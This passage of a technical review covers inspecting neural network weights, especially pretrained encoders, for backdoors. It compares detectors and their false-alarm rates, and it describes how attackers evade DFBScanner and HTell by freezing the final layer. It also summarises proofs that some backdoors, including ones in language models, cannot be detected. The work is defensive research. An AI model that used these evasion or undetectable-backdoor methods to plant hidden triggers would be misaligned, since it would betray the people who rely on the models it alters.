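| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – | – |

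Most of these results are excellent, and the detectors needed little compute. Computing weight statistics for all the networks in a round took 9 to 50 minutes, except in round 13, where computing singular values for many large tensors took about 34 hours.

Round 13 deserves more weight than the others because its teams were in the same position as a real inspector, who cannot collect examples of an unknown attacker's work in advance. The test networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and in how NIST had made them, and linear classification fell to chance. Only one method on the leaderboard scored above 0.8, and it worked by running each model and searching for the trigger.

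Detectors can still work after some changes of this sort. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small clothing classifiers, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark over the whole picture. Detectors trained on one trigger and tested on the other had AUCs of 0.83 to 1.0 with sorting, but the two groups of classifiers were otherwise the same, including their architecture and training recipe.

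The detectors also need enough training networks. Huster and colleagues found that the linear method generally needs about 50 of the same architecture. In TrojAI's ninth round, which covered nine combinations of language model and task, each detector had only about 23, and many did poorly. With networks from the test set added to the training data, the average AUC was still only 0.77.

A detector with a high AUC can still make serious individual mistakes, and the weight-statistics detector occasionally gave a wrong answer with great confidence. It outputs a probability but no trigger, so its user can't easily tell which answers are wrong. Reese and colleagues add that pruning and quantization change the distribution of weights in ways that can mimic or hide a backdoor, so an inspector shouldn't apply a detector trained on full-precision networks to a quantized copy.

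### Why large models hide edits better

Reese and colleagues think spare capacity is the main problem for weight analysis. A large network with an easy task has many weights that hardly matter, and an attacker can spread the backdoor over them in changes too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A small network with a hard task needs nearly all its weights, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably.

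Suppose a backdoor has to raise one neuron's output by 5.9 when the trigger appears. If the trigger activates a single input with strength 1, that input's weight has to rise by 5.9. If it activates 1,000 such inputs, each weight needs to rise by only 0.0059, well below the typical weight of 0.02 in the earlier example of a large matrix.

The evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't settle it. The TrojAI team that used weight statistics found that detection accuracy fell as networks grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. In round 9, on question answering, the linear method did better on the language models DistilBERT and Electra than on the more complex RoBERTa. However, Reese and colleagues warn that different architectures aren't strictly comparable, and that larger networks also produce more features, so a detector needs more examples to learn from. Some of the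 apparent effect of size may therefore come from having too few networks to train the detector on.

Huster and colleagues suggest choosing models no larger than their task requires, which would leave less spare capacity for a backdoor. That advice is hard to follow with a pretrained encoder, which is meant to serve tasks its developer didn't foresee. Learning to represent all kinds of pictures is much harder than sorting them into ten classes, so an encoder may have less spare capacity than its size suggests, though none of these studies measured it.

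### The detectors of May 2026

The two papers that retested the final-layer test each introduce their own detector. Both detectors focus on the end of an image classifier, but only one works by inspecting the weights.

DFBScanner, from Yu, Fang and colleagues, examines the final layer's weights and biases without running the model. It extends the idea of Fields and colleagues from one measurement to as many as 62, because different attacks disturb the final layer in different ways. One attack raised the target class's bias without changing its average weight, while others changed only the upper or lower end of the distribution of weights in the target's row. The measurements include the variance and norm of each class's row, the class's bias, and how much the row's direction differs from those of the other rows. DFBScanner combines them into a score per class and compares the pattern of scores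 with the average pattern in clean networks. If the two differ too much, it flags the network and reports the highest-scoring class as the target.

HTell, from Yu, Yin and colleagues, feeds random vectors into the model's prediction head, the last layer or layers that turn features into class probabilities, and averages the resulting probabilities. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the network assigns to the target class, so more of the random vectors fall in that region. With ten classes, an unbiased head would give each class an average probability of about 0.1. For one ten-class task, HTell's alarm threshold was 0.179. To choose suitable random vectors for an architecture, HTell also runs the rest of the network on noise.

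| | DFBScanner | HTell |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the suspect | No | Yes, the prediction head on random vectors, and the rest on noise for calibration |
| Networks used for calibration | 160 clean, 864 backdoored | 85 clean, 485 backdoored |
| Backdoored classifiers detected | 97.22% of 4,320 | 99.03% of 4,850 |
| Clean classifiers flagged | 4.19% of 382 | 2.11% of 426 |
| Attacks that flip single bits of quantized weights | 40 of 40 detected | 39 of 40 detected |
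| DFBA's direct edits | 64 of 64 detected | 64 of 64 detected |
| Time per model | About 1 millisecond | About 13 milliseconds |

DFBScanner's headline figures, from a smaller test, are slightly different. It detected 97.17% of tampered networks and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones, or two out of 210.

These results are much better than those of the single-model test, and they include edits made without any training. But they depend on calibration with hundreds of networks that have the same architectures and tasks as the test set, and mostly the same attacks. Yu and colleagues also tried DFBScanner without calibration, looking for outliers in batches of similar classifiers of which only a few were backdoored. In the batches with the most backdoors, it found 51 of 54 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This method could suit a repository that hosts many classifiers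 of one type, but it can't help someone who has only a single file.

An attacker can usually evade both detectors by training a clean classifier, freezing its final layer, and putting the backdoor entirely in the earlier layers. Against this strategy, DFBScanner detected 11.7% of the backdoored models on one dataset and 2.5% on another, and HTell detected 10.7% and 5.0%. The DFBScanner paper presents as partial reassurance that the strategy lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points. In the HTell paper, however, it lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and slightly raised the success rate, so reduced performance is unlikely to deter attackers. Moving HTell's random vectors one block earlier in the network brought detection back to around 90%, but an attacker could presumably freeze that block as well.

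### What an inspector can do with a bare encoder

Attacks on encoders resemble this evasion because an honest user adds the final layer after the tampering. DFBScanner can't examine an encoder that has no final layer, and its benchmark contains no classifiers built on backdoored encoders.

HTell did surprisingly well on such classifiers. It detected 119 of the 120, whereas the final-layer test flagged only three, and it flagged none of 60 clean ones. HTell probably works because an altered encoder also slightly distorts the features of ordinary pictures, and the classifier's decision regions adapt to that distortion. The result needs repeating because all the encoders had the same architecture and the same small pretraining dataset, and the paper doesn't report how many different encoders there were. If the 120 classifiers shared only a few, HTell may have learned to recognise those encoders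 instead of backdoors in general. An inspector using HTell would also need labelled pictures to train a classifier, and a set of clean and backdoored encoders for calibration.

Moments, norms and singular values don't depend on classes, so an inspector can compute them for every tensor in an encoder. The closest evidence that they would help comes from a detector that used sorted weights and reached an AUC of 0.90 on vision transformers trained from scratch to recognise traffic signs. Those networks were classifiers, and the detector may have relied partly on their final layers.

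The practical obstacle is obtaining about 50 encoders of the same architecture, some clean and some backdoored. Fine-tuning them from a published base would be affordable, but an inspector with a trusted copy of the suspect's base could use the better method of subtracting it from the suspect. Without that copy, the inspector would have to train dozens of encoders from scratch, which would be very expensive for a model like CLIP. Public encoders of the same architecture would be cheaper, but their developers used different data and training recipes, and the inspector can't be sure that they are clean. A detector built on them would have the same mismatch that reduced linear classification to guessing in round 13.

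## Proofs that some edits cannot be found in the weights

Attackers found ways to evade Khilar's method, DFBScanner and HTell when they knew how these methods worked. Hong and colleagues argued informally that no complete defence exists. Someone who edits weights directly has more freedom than someone who can only poison training data, and can rearrange an edit to avoid whatever trace the defender looks for.

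That argument generalises from the defences people have tried. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) find it plausible that some of the hand edits are undetectable, but object that Hong and colleagues never defined what it means for an edit to leave no artefacts. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gives a definition and proves that backdoors in a few simple kinds of network meet it.

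### The inspector's game

The definition can be stated as a game. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either trains a model honestly or runs the attacker's procedure. The inspector receives the finished model, including every weight, and must decide which of the two produced it. The inspector may know the training algorithm, the training data and the attacker's general method, but not the attacker's secret key.

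The inspector's advantage is

|2 × (probability of a correct answer) − 1|

Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect inspector has an advantage of 1. An inspector who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12. The advantage also equals the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector's advantage over random guessing shrinks towards zero as models get larger. This definition covers efficient inspectors that nobody has invented yet, but it gives no figure for the advantage on a network of any particular size.

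An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. The result also depends on which clean models the referee hands out, so a proof that uses unrealistic clean models provides little information about real inspections.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to backdoor any classifier so that no one can detect the backdoor by running the model. The method adds a digital signature check alongside the network, and an input with a valid signature triggers the backdoor. But they don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model, and an inspection of the architecture would reveal the added operations. Only their results for inspectors who can see the weights are relevant to weight inspection.

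### Networks with a random first layer

The main proof of this kind has three premises:

1. **The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never trained.** The network multiplies the input by these weights and applies a cosine, and training adjusts only the output layer. This design is called random Fourier features.
2. **The attacker runs the honest algorithm on the honest data** and tampers only with the random numbers for the hidden layer.
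3. **Continuous Learning With Errors is hard.** This is the problem of telling ordinary random vectors from vectors that look the same except along one secret direction, where their values cluster at regular intervals. Solving it efficiently would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which much of the newest cryptography relies.

Suppose an efficient inspector could win the game against this attacker. Then anyone could take vectors of unknown origin, use them as a hidden layer, train the output layer in the usual way, and show the network to the inspector. The verdict would reveal whether the vectors were ordinary, which contradicts the third premise. So if the premise is true, no such inspector exists.

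The attacker can flip the classification of any input by adding the same small secret pattern to it. Even if the supplier had to prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data, the customer could still receive the backdoored network, unless the proof also covered the random numbers the algorithm used.

The backdoor has weaknesses even though an inspector may be unable to detect it. Anyone who has both a triggered input and the original can recover the secret pattern by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives its owner little special power.

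The larger limitation is the first premise, because modern encoders train their initially random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern could survive this training.

### Sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for networks that use ReLUs instead of cosines. It relies on a different hard problem, sparse PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and in the sparse version the direction involves only a few of the coordinates. Later researchers have used sparse PCA for more realistic networks.

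The problem is to decide which of two distributions produced a set of vectors:

clean: g ~ N(0, I)

backdoored: g ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Each vector g holds the incoming weights of one neuron. In the clean case, the weights are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1. In the backdoored case, the variance rises to 1 + θ along a secret direction v, a vector of length 1 with only k nonzero entries.

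For example, with three inputs, v = (0.71, 0, 0.71) and θ = 1, the variance of the first and third weights rises from 1 to 1.5, and their correlation is about 0.33. An inspector who examined a few hundred neurons would notice that these two weights tend to be large together.

Now take a layer of 10,000 neurons with 10,000 inputs each. Let v have 100 nonzero entries of 0.1, and let θ be 0.8.

| Measurement | Clean | Backdoored | Sampling error in a clean layer |
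|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one affected weight | 1 | 1.008 | 0.014 |
| Covariance of two affected weights | 0 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Variance along v | 1 | 1.8 | 0.014 |

The variance along v would show whether the weights were edited, but measuring it requires knowing v. The edit's effect on any single weight or pair of weights is smaller than the sampling error, and an exhaustive search would have to check more than 10²⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 inputs out of 10,000.

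Ordinary PCA doesn't help either, because with so many directions, some will show a high variance by chance. In a clean layer of this size, the true variance is 1 in every direction, but the largest measured variance would be about 4, so a planted variance of 1.8 doesn't stand out.

Sparse PCA is thought to be hard, though nobody has proved it, because an efficient solution would also solve the planted clique problem, which researchers have worked on for decades. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends. The largest group of mutual friends will have about 20 members. If someone secretly makes 50 people all friends with one another, that group is far larger than chance would produce, yet no known efficient method reliably finds a group much smaller than the square root of the population, which here is 100.

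The guarantee from sparse PCA is also weaker than is usual in cryptography, because the inspector's advantage tends to zero at an unspecified rate.

### Deeper networks, under special conditions

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction to one hidden layer. Its proof allows any training method, but requires the developer to scramble the finished network before releasing it. This step, called indistinguishability obfuscation, keeps the network's behaviour while making its workings unreadable.

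The attack stays hidden only if honest developers scramble their models too, since otherwise the scrambling would expose the attacker. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that companies might do this to protect trade secrets and private training data. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and a scrambled encoder would not resemble the published architecture.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even an inspector with unlimited computing power has little chance of detecting the edit, which makes their result stronger in one respect. Their result is also the closest to feature extractors. The attacker knows a secret pattern that can be added to any input to produce a very different input with almost the same output vector. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the output vectors of an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than those of two different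 boots.

This works because clean networks of the same kind also contain such patterns. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find one by brute force, but finding one wouldn't show that the network was backdoored. The attacker knows a pattern that nobody else can find efficiently, and that knowledge leaves almost no trace in the file.

The proof requires a frozen first layer of random weights that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m. The inspector's best possible advantage is then roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For example, compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives an advantage of about 0.1. The proof also requires that the inputs be whole numbers, as pixel values are, and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Popular image encoders normally have a trained first layer, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

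### Pretrained classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse PCA to pretrained image classifiers. No formula describes how honestly trained weights are distributed, so the paper constructs the clean models for the game by adding a little random noise to the incoming weights of some neurons in the original classifier's last layers. The backdoored models have the same kind of noise plus a faint sparse pattern.

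The argument runs as follows:

1. The original classifier is confident. For nearly every input, its top class leads the others by at least some fixed margin.
2. The noise is too small to overturn that lead, so the noisy classifier gives the same answers as the original. If the original has no backdoor, neither does the noisy one, and a sound detector must pass it.
3. The pattern is faint enough, compared with the noise, that telling the backdoored classifier from the noisy one is as hard as sparse PCA.
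4. If sparse PCA is hard, an efficient detector must therefore flag both at nearly the same rate.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three architectures and three tasks, with ten runs of each. The figures are average percentages, and the "trigger on original" column is the baseline without a backdoor.

| Task | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger on original | Attack success rate |
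|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Small convolutional | 80.2 | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 18.6 | 99.6 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Small convolutional | 91.1 | 85.2 | 28.6 | 75.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 |
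| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Small convolutional | 88.7 | 80.8 | 11.6 | 75.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 |

The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, but it lowered the convolutional networks' accuracy by 6 to 9 points. The noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. An inspector who had test pictures and knew the original's accuracy could therefore often tell the backdoored network from one with only the noise added, which the theorem rules out for large enough networks. The guarantee evidently doesn't fully hold for the convolutional networks at these sizes. It is more believable for the vision transformers, which lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

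Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 (0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN). With ten models of each kind per test, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16, because the measure counts a chance difference in either direction as an advantage. Overall, then, the detectors did little or no better than guessing, although UNICORN flagged nine of ten backdoored ResNet-18 models for house numbers and four of ten clean ones.

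All three detectors search for triggers by running the model. For tools that inspect weights, such as DFBScanner, the claim of undetectability depends on the theorem alone.

#### What an inspector with the published weights would see

The attack changes only the layers after the feature encoder, so someone who keeps just the encoder and trains a new classifier on top discards the altered layers. The theorem doesn't cover edits inside an encoder. Choudhary and colleagues say that networks without these final layers would need a different argument.

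The choice of clean model matters even more. An inspector who subtracted the published weights from the suspect's would see that someone had changed the incoming weights of certain neurons. According to the theorem, the inspector still couldn't tell whether the change was only noise or noise with a backdoor in it. But honest suppliers have no obvious reason to add random noise to part of a classifier, so the inspector can reject the file for that reason alone. If the supplier claimed to distribute an exact copy, the digest check would already have failed.

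*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that the noisy model would not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection by pointing out that a detector has to judge what a model does, not how it came about. They are right if the question is whether the model contains a backdoor. But if an inspector wants to know whether someone has tampered with the model, the noise is evidence that someone has.

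### A conjecture about ordinary training

Eggen and colleagues try to avoid the artificial noise. Any trained classifier has internal directions that separate its classes, for instance deer from horses. Their attack strengthens one of these directions instead of adding a random one, and the resulting network differs from its clean counterpart only in the output layer.

To detect the change from a single model, an inspector would have to tell whether an unusually strong direction came from training or from an attacker. Training also produces strong directions, and nobody can write down the distribution of a trained network's weights. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can tell which source a direction came from, but they haven't proved it.

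They acknowledge that the proof from random networks doesn't carry over, partly because their direction isn't secret in the same way. An inspector can estimate it by looking for what separates two classes. They also have no rule for how strong the change can be before it becomes detectable. The conjecture covers only inspectors who have no clean model and can't train one, such as a customer with little computing power who orders a model from a supplier.

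The researchers tested 16 pairs of classes from everyday photographs and medical images. The backdoored models classified triggered pictures from one class as the other between 85% and 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse identified none of the backdoors. But the triggers often worked without any edit. One trigger made an unedited vision transformer mistake cars for trucks 91% of the time, and the backdoor raised this only to 95%. For one pair of blood cell types, the backdoor raised the rate from 0% to 89%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by up to 3 percentage points in the vision transformers and up to 9 in ResNet-18, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal some of these edits.

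### The argument that triggers can be relearned

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, concludes that if an attacker installs a backdoor by poisoning the training data, a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs trigger it. This at first seems to contradict the proofs above.

In a poisoning attack, the model can learn the rule for which inputs are triggers only from the labels of its training examples. The backdoor works on new inputs only if training infers the rule from those examples, so the attacker's training procedure is itself a method for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the defender can't learn it, but the backdoor also fails because the model can't learn it either.

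Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't change this. Suppose inputs are lists of three digits and the key is (3, 7, 4). The rule multiplies each digit by the matching number in the key and adds the results. The input is a trigger if the last digit of the sum is 5 or more. For example, (2, 5, 1) is a trigger because 6 + 35 + 4 = 45, but (2, 6, 1) isn't, because its sum is 52.

Kaneko tried a harder version of this rule, with 16 numbers from 0 to 1023, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, Kaneko also tried an easier rule that depended on only one of the 16 numbers, in a secret position. The scores are for inputs that neither side had seen, and random guessing would score 0.5.

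| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One number in a secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Weighted sum of all 16 numbers | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples. They had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice. The attacker's models scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the reconstructions scored 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks evade the detectors they were designed to evade, but that doesn't make their triggers hard to learn.

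The result is of limited use to someone inspecting weights, because the defender in the proof never reads them. The defender relearns the rule from labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs, which someone who has just downloaded an encoder does not have. Kaneko suggests that the examples could come from deliberate attack testing or from investigating an incident, but by then the defender already knows about the backdoor. The theorem is explicitly about reconstructing a rule, not detecting whether one exists.

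In one experiment, Kaneko started with only the backdoored model. The trigger consisted of up to ten secret strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then ran the model on them to get labels. This worked well for up to eight strings, though it usually took more examples than using the true labels did. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

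Khilar regards recovering trigger words from fine-tuned models as an instance of Kaneko's claim. Khilar's result is consistent with that claim, but Kaneko's theorem doesn't predict it, because Khilar's method had no labelled examples.

### Why the two sides don't contradict each other

Khilar identifies the main difference between the two sides' assumptions, which is who makes the weights. The impossibility proofs let the attacker construct the weights, or at least choose the random numbers used to make them. In Kaneko's theorem, the attacker can only supply labels, and training does the rest. The two sides also differ in what they let the inspector use.

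| Result | How the backdoor gets in | What the inspector has | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Rigged random numbers in an untrained layer | The whole model and its training data | Detection is as hard as a lattice problem or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | A rewritten model, then scrambling | The whole scrambled model | No efficient detection, if honest models are scrambled too |
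| Bogdanov and colleagues | Rigged random numbers in a frozen first layer | The whole model and unlimited computing power | Detection is nearly impossible |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Direct edits after the encoder | The whole model | The backdoor is as hard to tell from added noise as sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues | A direct edit to the output layer | The whole model, but no clean one | Detection is conjectured to be impractical |
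| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned training data | The whole model and labelled triggers | The defender can relearn the trigger rule |

When a backdoor is impossible to detect, recovering its trigger from the weights is also impossible, because finding a working trigger would reveal the backdoor. Khilar accepts this and doesn't claim the method would work against an attacker who constructs the weights.

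The attacks on real encoders don't clearly fit either case. Although Kaneko didn't test encoders, Jia and colleagues' attack resembles Kaneko's setting because the training objective has to specify which pictures carry the trigger. Their trigger, a white square, is also very easy to learn from examples.

The hand edits, the formula-based edits and the edits written by language models are all made without training, so Kaneko's argument does not help detect them. None of them relies on a hard mathematical problem, so the impossibility proofs do not apply to them either. Whether an inspector can find such an edit in an encoder depends on the edit and on what the encoder can be compared with, and only experiments can show how often inspection succeeds.

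## Deciding what to do with an inspection result

Without a matching digest or an exact rebuild, an inspector usually has to compare a score with a threshold. A model that scores above the threshold is less likely to have been tampered with than it may seem, because clean models almost certainly far outnumber tampered ones.

### How much an alarm means

A detector that catches 98% of tampered models and flags 4% of clean ones would perform roughly as well as the final-layer test did on classifiers with polygon triggers. If someone ran it on 100,000 downloaded models, 100 of them tampered, it would flag 98 of the tampered models and 3,996 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 2.4% of the 4,094 flagged models would be tampered.

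The share of tampered models among those tested, called the base rate, has an enormous effect on this figure:

| Base rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 73% |
| 1 in 2 | 96% |

The last row resembles TrojAI's collections, where about half the networks had trojans. A detector can therefore do very well in a competition and still produce mostly false alarms at a public repository. Nobody knows the real base rate there, so 1 in 1,000 is an assumption.

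The calculation is easier with odds. The inspector multiplies the odds before the test by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 98/4 = 24.5. Odds of 1 to 999 become 24.5 to 999, the same 2.4% probability as before. If a second test catches 99% of tampered models and flags 2% of clean ones, an alarm from it multiplies the odds by 49.5 and brings the probability to about 55%. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both react to unusually large weights, a harmless model with such weights can set off both.

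Other evidence changes the starting odds that a file was tampered with. A file from a lookalike account, or one with a digest mismatch that the supplier can't explain, deserves much more suspicion than a random download.

### Setting a threshold

A threshold copied from a paper may not suit the model being inspected. The inspector should run the detector on clean models from the same family, with the same architecture and number format and as similar a training history as possible. If the inspector sets the threshold at the highest of their n scores, a new clean model made in the same way has, on average, a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. The false positive rate is therefore about 5% with 19 clean models and 1% with 99. If 1 in 1,000 inspected models has been tampered with and the false positive rate is 5%, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector never missed a tampered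 model.

These rates hold only if the suspect model was trained similarly to the clean models. Reese and colleagues report that when TrojAI's evaluators varied the conditions, many detectors handled new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the model's accuracy. False alarms also sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool) a clean model had received. Unfamiliar training methods can therefore raise a model's score without any tampering.

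Quantization can do the same, so if the suspect model is quantized, the inspector should quantize the clean models with the same settings before scoring them. Similarly, if the supplier merged two fine-tuned models, the inspector can merge pairs of clean fine-tuned models for comparison, although the TrojAI report doesn't measure the effect of merging.

### Running the encoder in isolation

Tests that run the model are worth adding when the file checks are inconclusive and either the weights look suspicious or a mistake would have serious consequences. The inspector should load only the tensors into official code, on a machine without network access or confidential data.

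Scanning a classifier built on an encoder can miss a backdoor in the encoder. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The encoder had been backdoored to treat images containing a trigger like a picture of a house number. Three classifiers were built on it, and each was scanned with Neural Cleanse. The house-number classifier scored 2.18, above the alarm threshold of 2. The classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs scored 1.23 and 1.49, because the attacker's target wasn't among their classes. To find the backdoor this way, an inspector would have had to guess which task the attacker was targeting.

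#### Searching for a trigger in feature space

The same paper introduced DECREE, the first method to search for triggers in the encoder itself. It works because a backdoored encoder gives nearly the same vector to every picture with the trigger. Adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between different pictures from 0.24 to 0.99 in one backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

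DECREE starts with a random pattern and a mask that controls how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It adjusts both until the encoder gives nearly identical vectors for all the pictures with the pattern applied, with an average similarity above 0.99, while making the mask as small as possible. Any encoder will give similar vectors if the pattern hides most of the picture, but a backdoored one does so with only a small patch. DECREE flags the encoder if the pattern takes up less than about a tenth of the picture. For pictures 32 pixels wide, that is 102 of the 1,024 pixels, and the white square in Jia and colleagues' attack covers 100.

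The search needs no labels and also worked with pictures from outside the encoder's training data. It caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose backdoor imitated a caption instead of a picture. On small encoders, the search took 15 to 20 seconds, while older scanners took 2 to 10 minutes, plus the time to train a classifier.

These conditions were favourable because, for backdoors that imitated a picture, Feng and colleagues included only encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99%, and weaker backdoors can be harder to find. TrojAI's evaluators took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and tried them on a dozen language models with weaker backdoors, where the worst did roughly no better than chance. DECREE can also miss triggers spread over the whole picture. An attacker who knew the method evaded it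 by raising the pattern's size to 0.14, though this reduced the attack success rate on one task from 99.9% to 69.9%. DECREE doesn't handle text triggers. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) tries to fill this gap with a detector for text encoders.

#### Screening individual pictures

*BackdoorIDS* checks a single picture for a trigger rather than checking the encoder for tampering, and it needs only the picture and the encoder. It divides the picture into 256 patches, covers them one by one in random order, and records the encoder's vector after each step until three-quarters are covered. It uses the distances among the first five vectors to set the scale for what counts as close. A clustering program then groups the vectors, and the method flags the picture if there is more than one group, which suggests the sudden jump that occurs when a trigger stops working.

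In tests of four attacks, one of them on two encoders, the method caught 83 to 97% of triggered pictures but flagged 17 to 28% of clean ones. In one test with about 5% triggered pictures, 2,138 of the 2,661 alarms were false. A CLIP classifier's accuracy fell from 61% to 47% when each false alarm is counted as an error, while the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 4%. The method took about 0.2 seconds per picture for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for the vision-language model LLaVA.

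This method could be worthwhile for someone who has to keep using a suspect encoder. It is little help in deciding whether to accept one, because every alarm will be false if the inspector has only clean pictures. Heavy JPEG compression also made the method useless on one CLIP encoder.

#### Testing a list of classes

In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) consider a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to the company's own classes. The provider freezes both encoders and trains a small extra network that adjusts the text prompt for each picture. A dishonest provider can put a backdoor in this network, and a test of the encoders alone would not detect it.

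The inspector needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled pictures that belong to none of them. For each class, the method searches for a single faint pattern that covers the whole picture and makes the model assign every picture to that class. The pattern may change each pixel value by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. At each of 32 steps, the search tries to raise the chosen class's score relative to that of the highest-scoring other class. A class looks suspicious if the search succeeds easily and the resulting pattern also works on new pictures.

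Jindal and colleagues tested one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets. The method classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. It scanned 50 classes in under an hour on a data-centre GPU, while Neural Cleanse took six hours.

The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because calling every model backdoored would have been right 80% of the time. Only ten of the models were clean, and one of them caused a false alarm. If the true false positive rate were 10% and 1 in 1,000 models were backdoored, only about 1% of alarms would be correct. The default threshold is also questionable. The method raises an alarm when the highest class score is 2 standard deviations above the average. If 50 class scores followed a bell curve, this would happen in about two-thirds of clean models. The scores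 evidently don't follow one, but this is still a good reason to take the paper's advice and calibrate the threshold on known models.

For encoders, the paper offers only a small extra check. The researchers put backdoors into CLIP's image encoder with three kinds of trigger, and the unchanged method distinguished clean from poisoned models every time. It would presumably miss a backdoor whose target wasn't on the inspector's list. They also tested an attacker who trained the extra network to respond to the exact trigger but not to near copies. The method still detected the backdoor, and the attack became 30 to 40% less successful.

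A test of the encoder as delivered may not hold after fine-tuning, which can activate a hidden backdoor like the one in *Poison-then-Hide*.

### Weight analysis or trigger search?

TrojAI's teams worked on both weight analysis and trigger search. Weight analysis takes much less computation per model because a trained detector can check each network with a single quick calculation, whereas a trigger search has to start again for every network and often for every class. One team's search program, K-Arm, cut the search time by 62 to 99% by concentrating on the most promising classes. But weight analysis takes a lot of work at the start, because someone has to build a varied collection of clean and backdoored networks to train the detector.

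Different methods did better in different rounds. Trigger search was clearly ahead in round 13, but in round 11, on image classification, the listed trigger search had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.99 for the linear weight detector. Reese and colleagues consider trigger search arguably the more successful approach overall, especially as the models grew. However, they consider traditional searches infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible text inputs.

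Trigger search also produces better evidence. Weight analysis gives a probability of tampering, while a search gives a pattern that anyone can test by adding it to a picture. But the pattern may be hard to interpret. One team used image-generating software to make recovered triggers clearer and entered them in a competition. In the competition's survey, 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. The clownfish was identified by 92% of them, but the apple by only 3%.

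A working trigger doesn't prove tampering either. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a search can find such shortcuts in clean networks. A program called Ex-Ray is designed to rule them out in classifiers by checking whether the trigger changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes. If two people's faces differ only in the nose, a "trigger" that amounts to the second person's nose is probably natural. For a bare encoder, the best control is a trusted copy of the published version. If the same pattern works equally well on that copy, the re-uploader didn't put it there.

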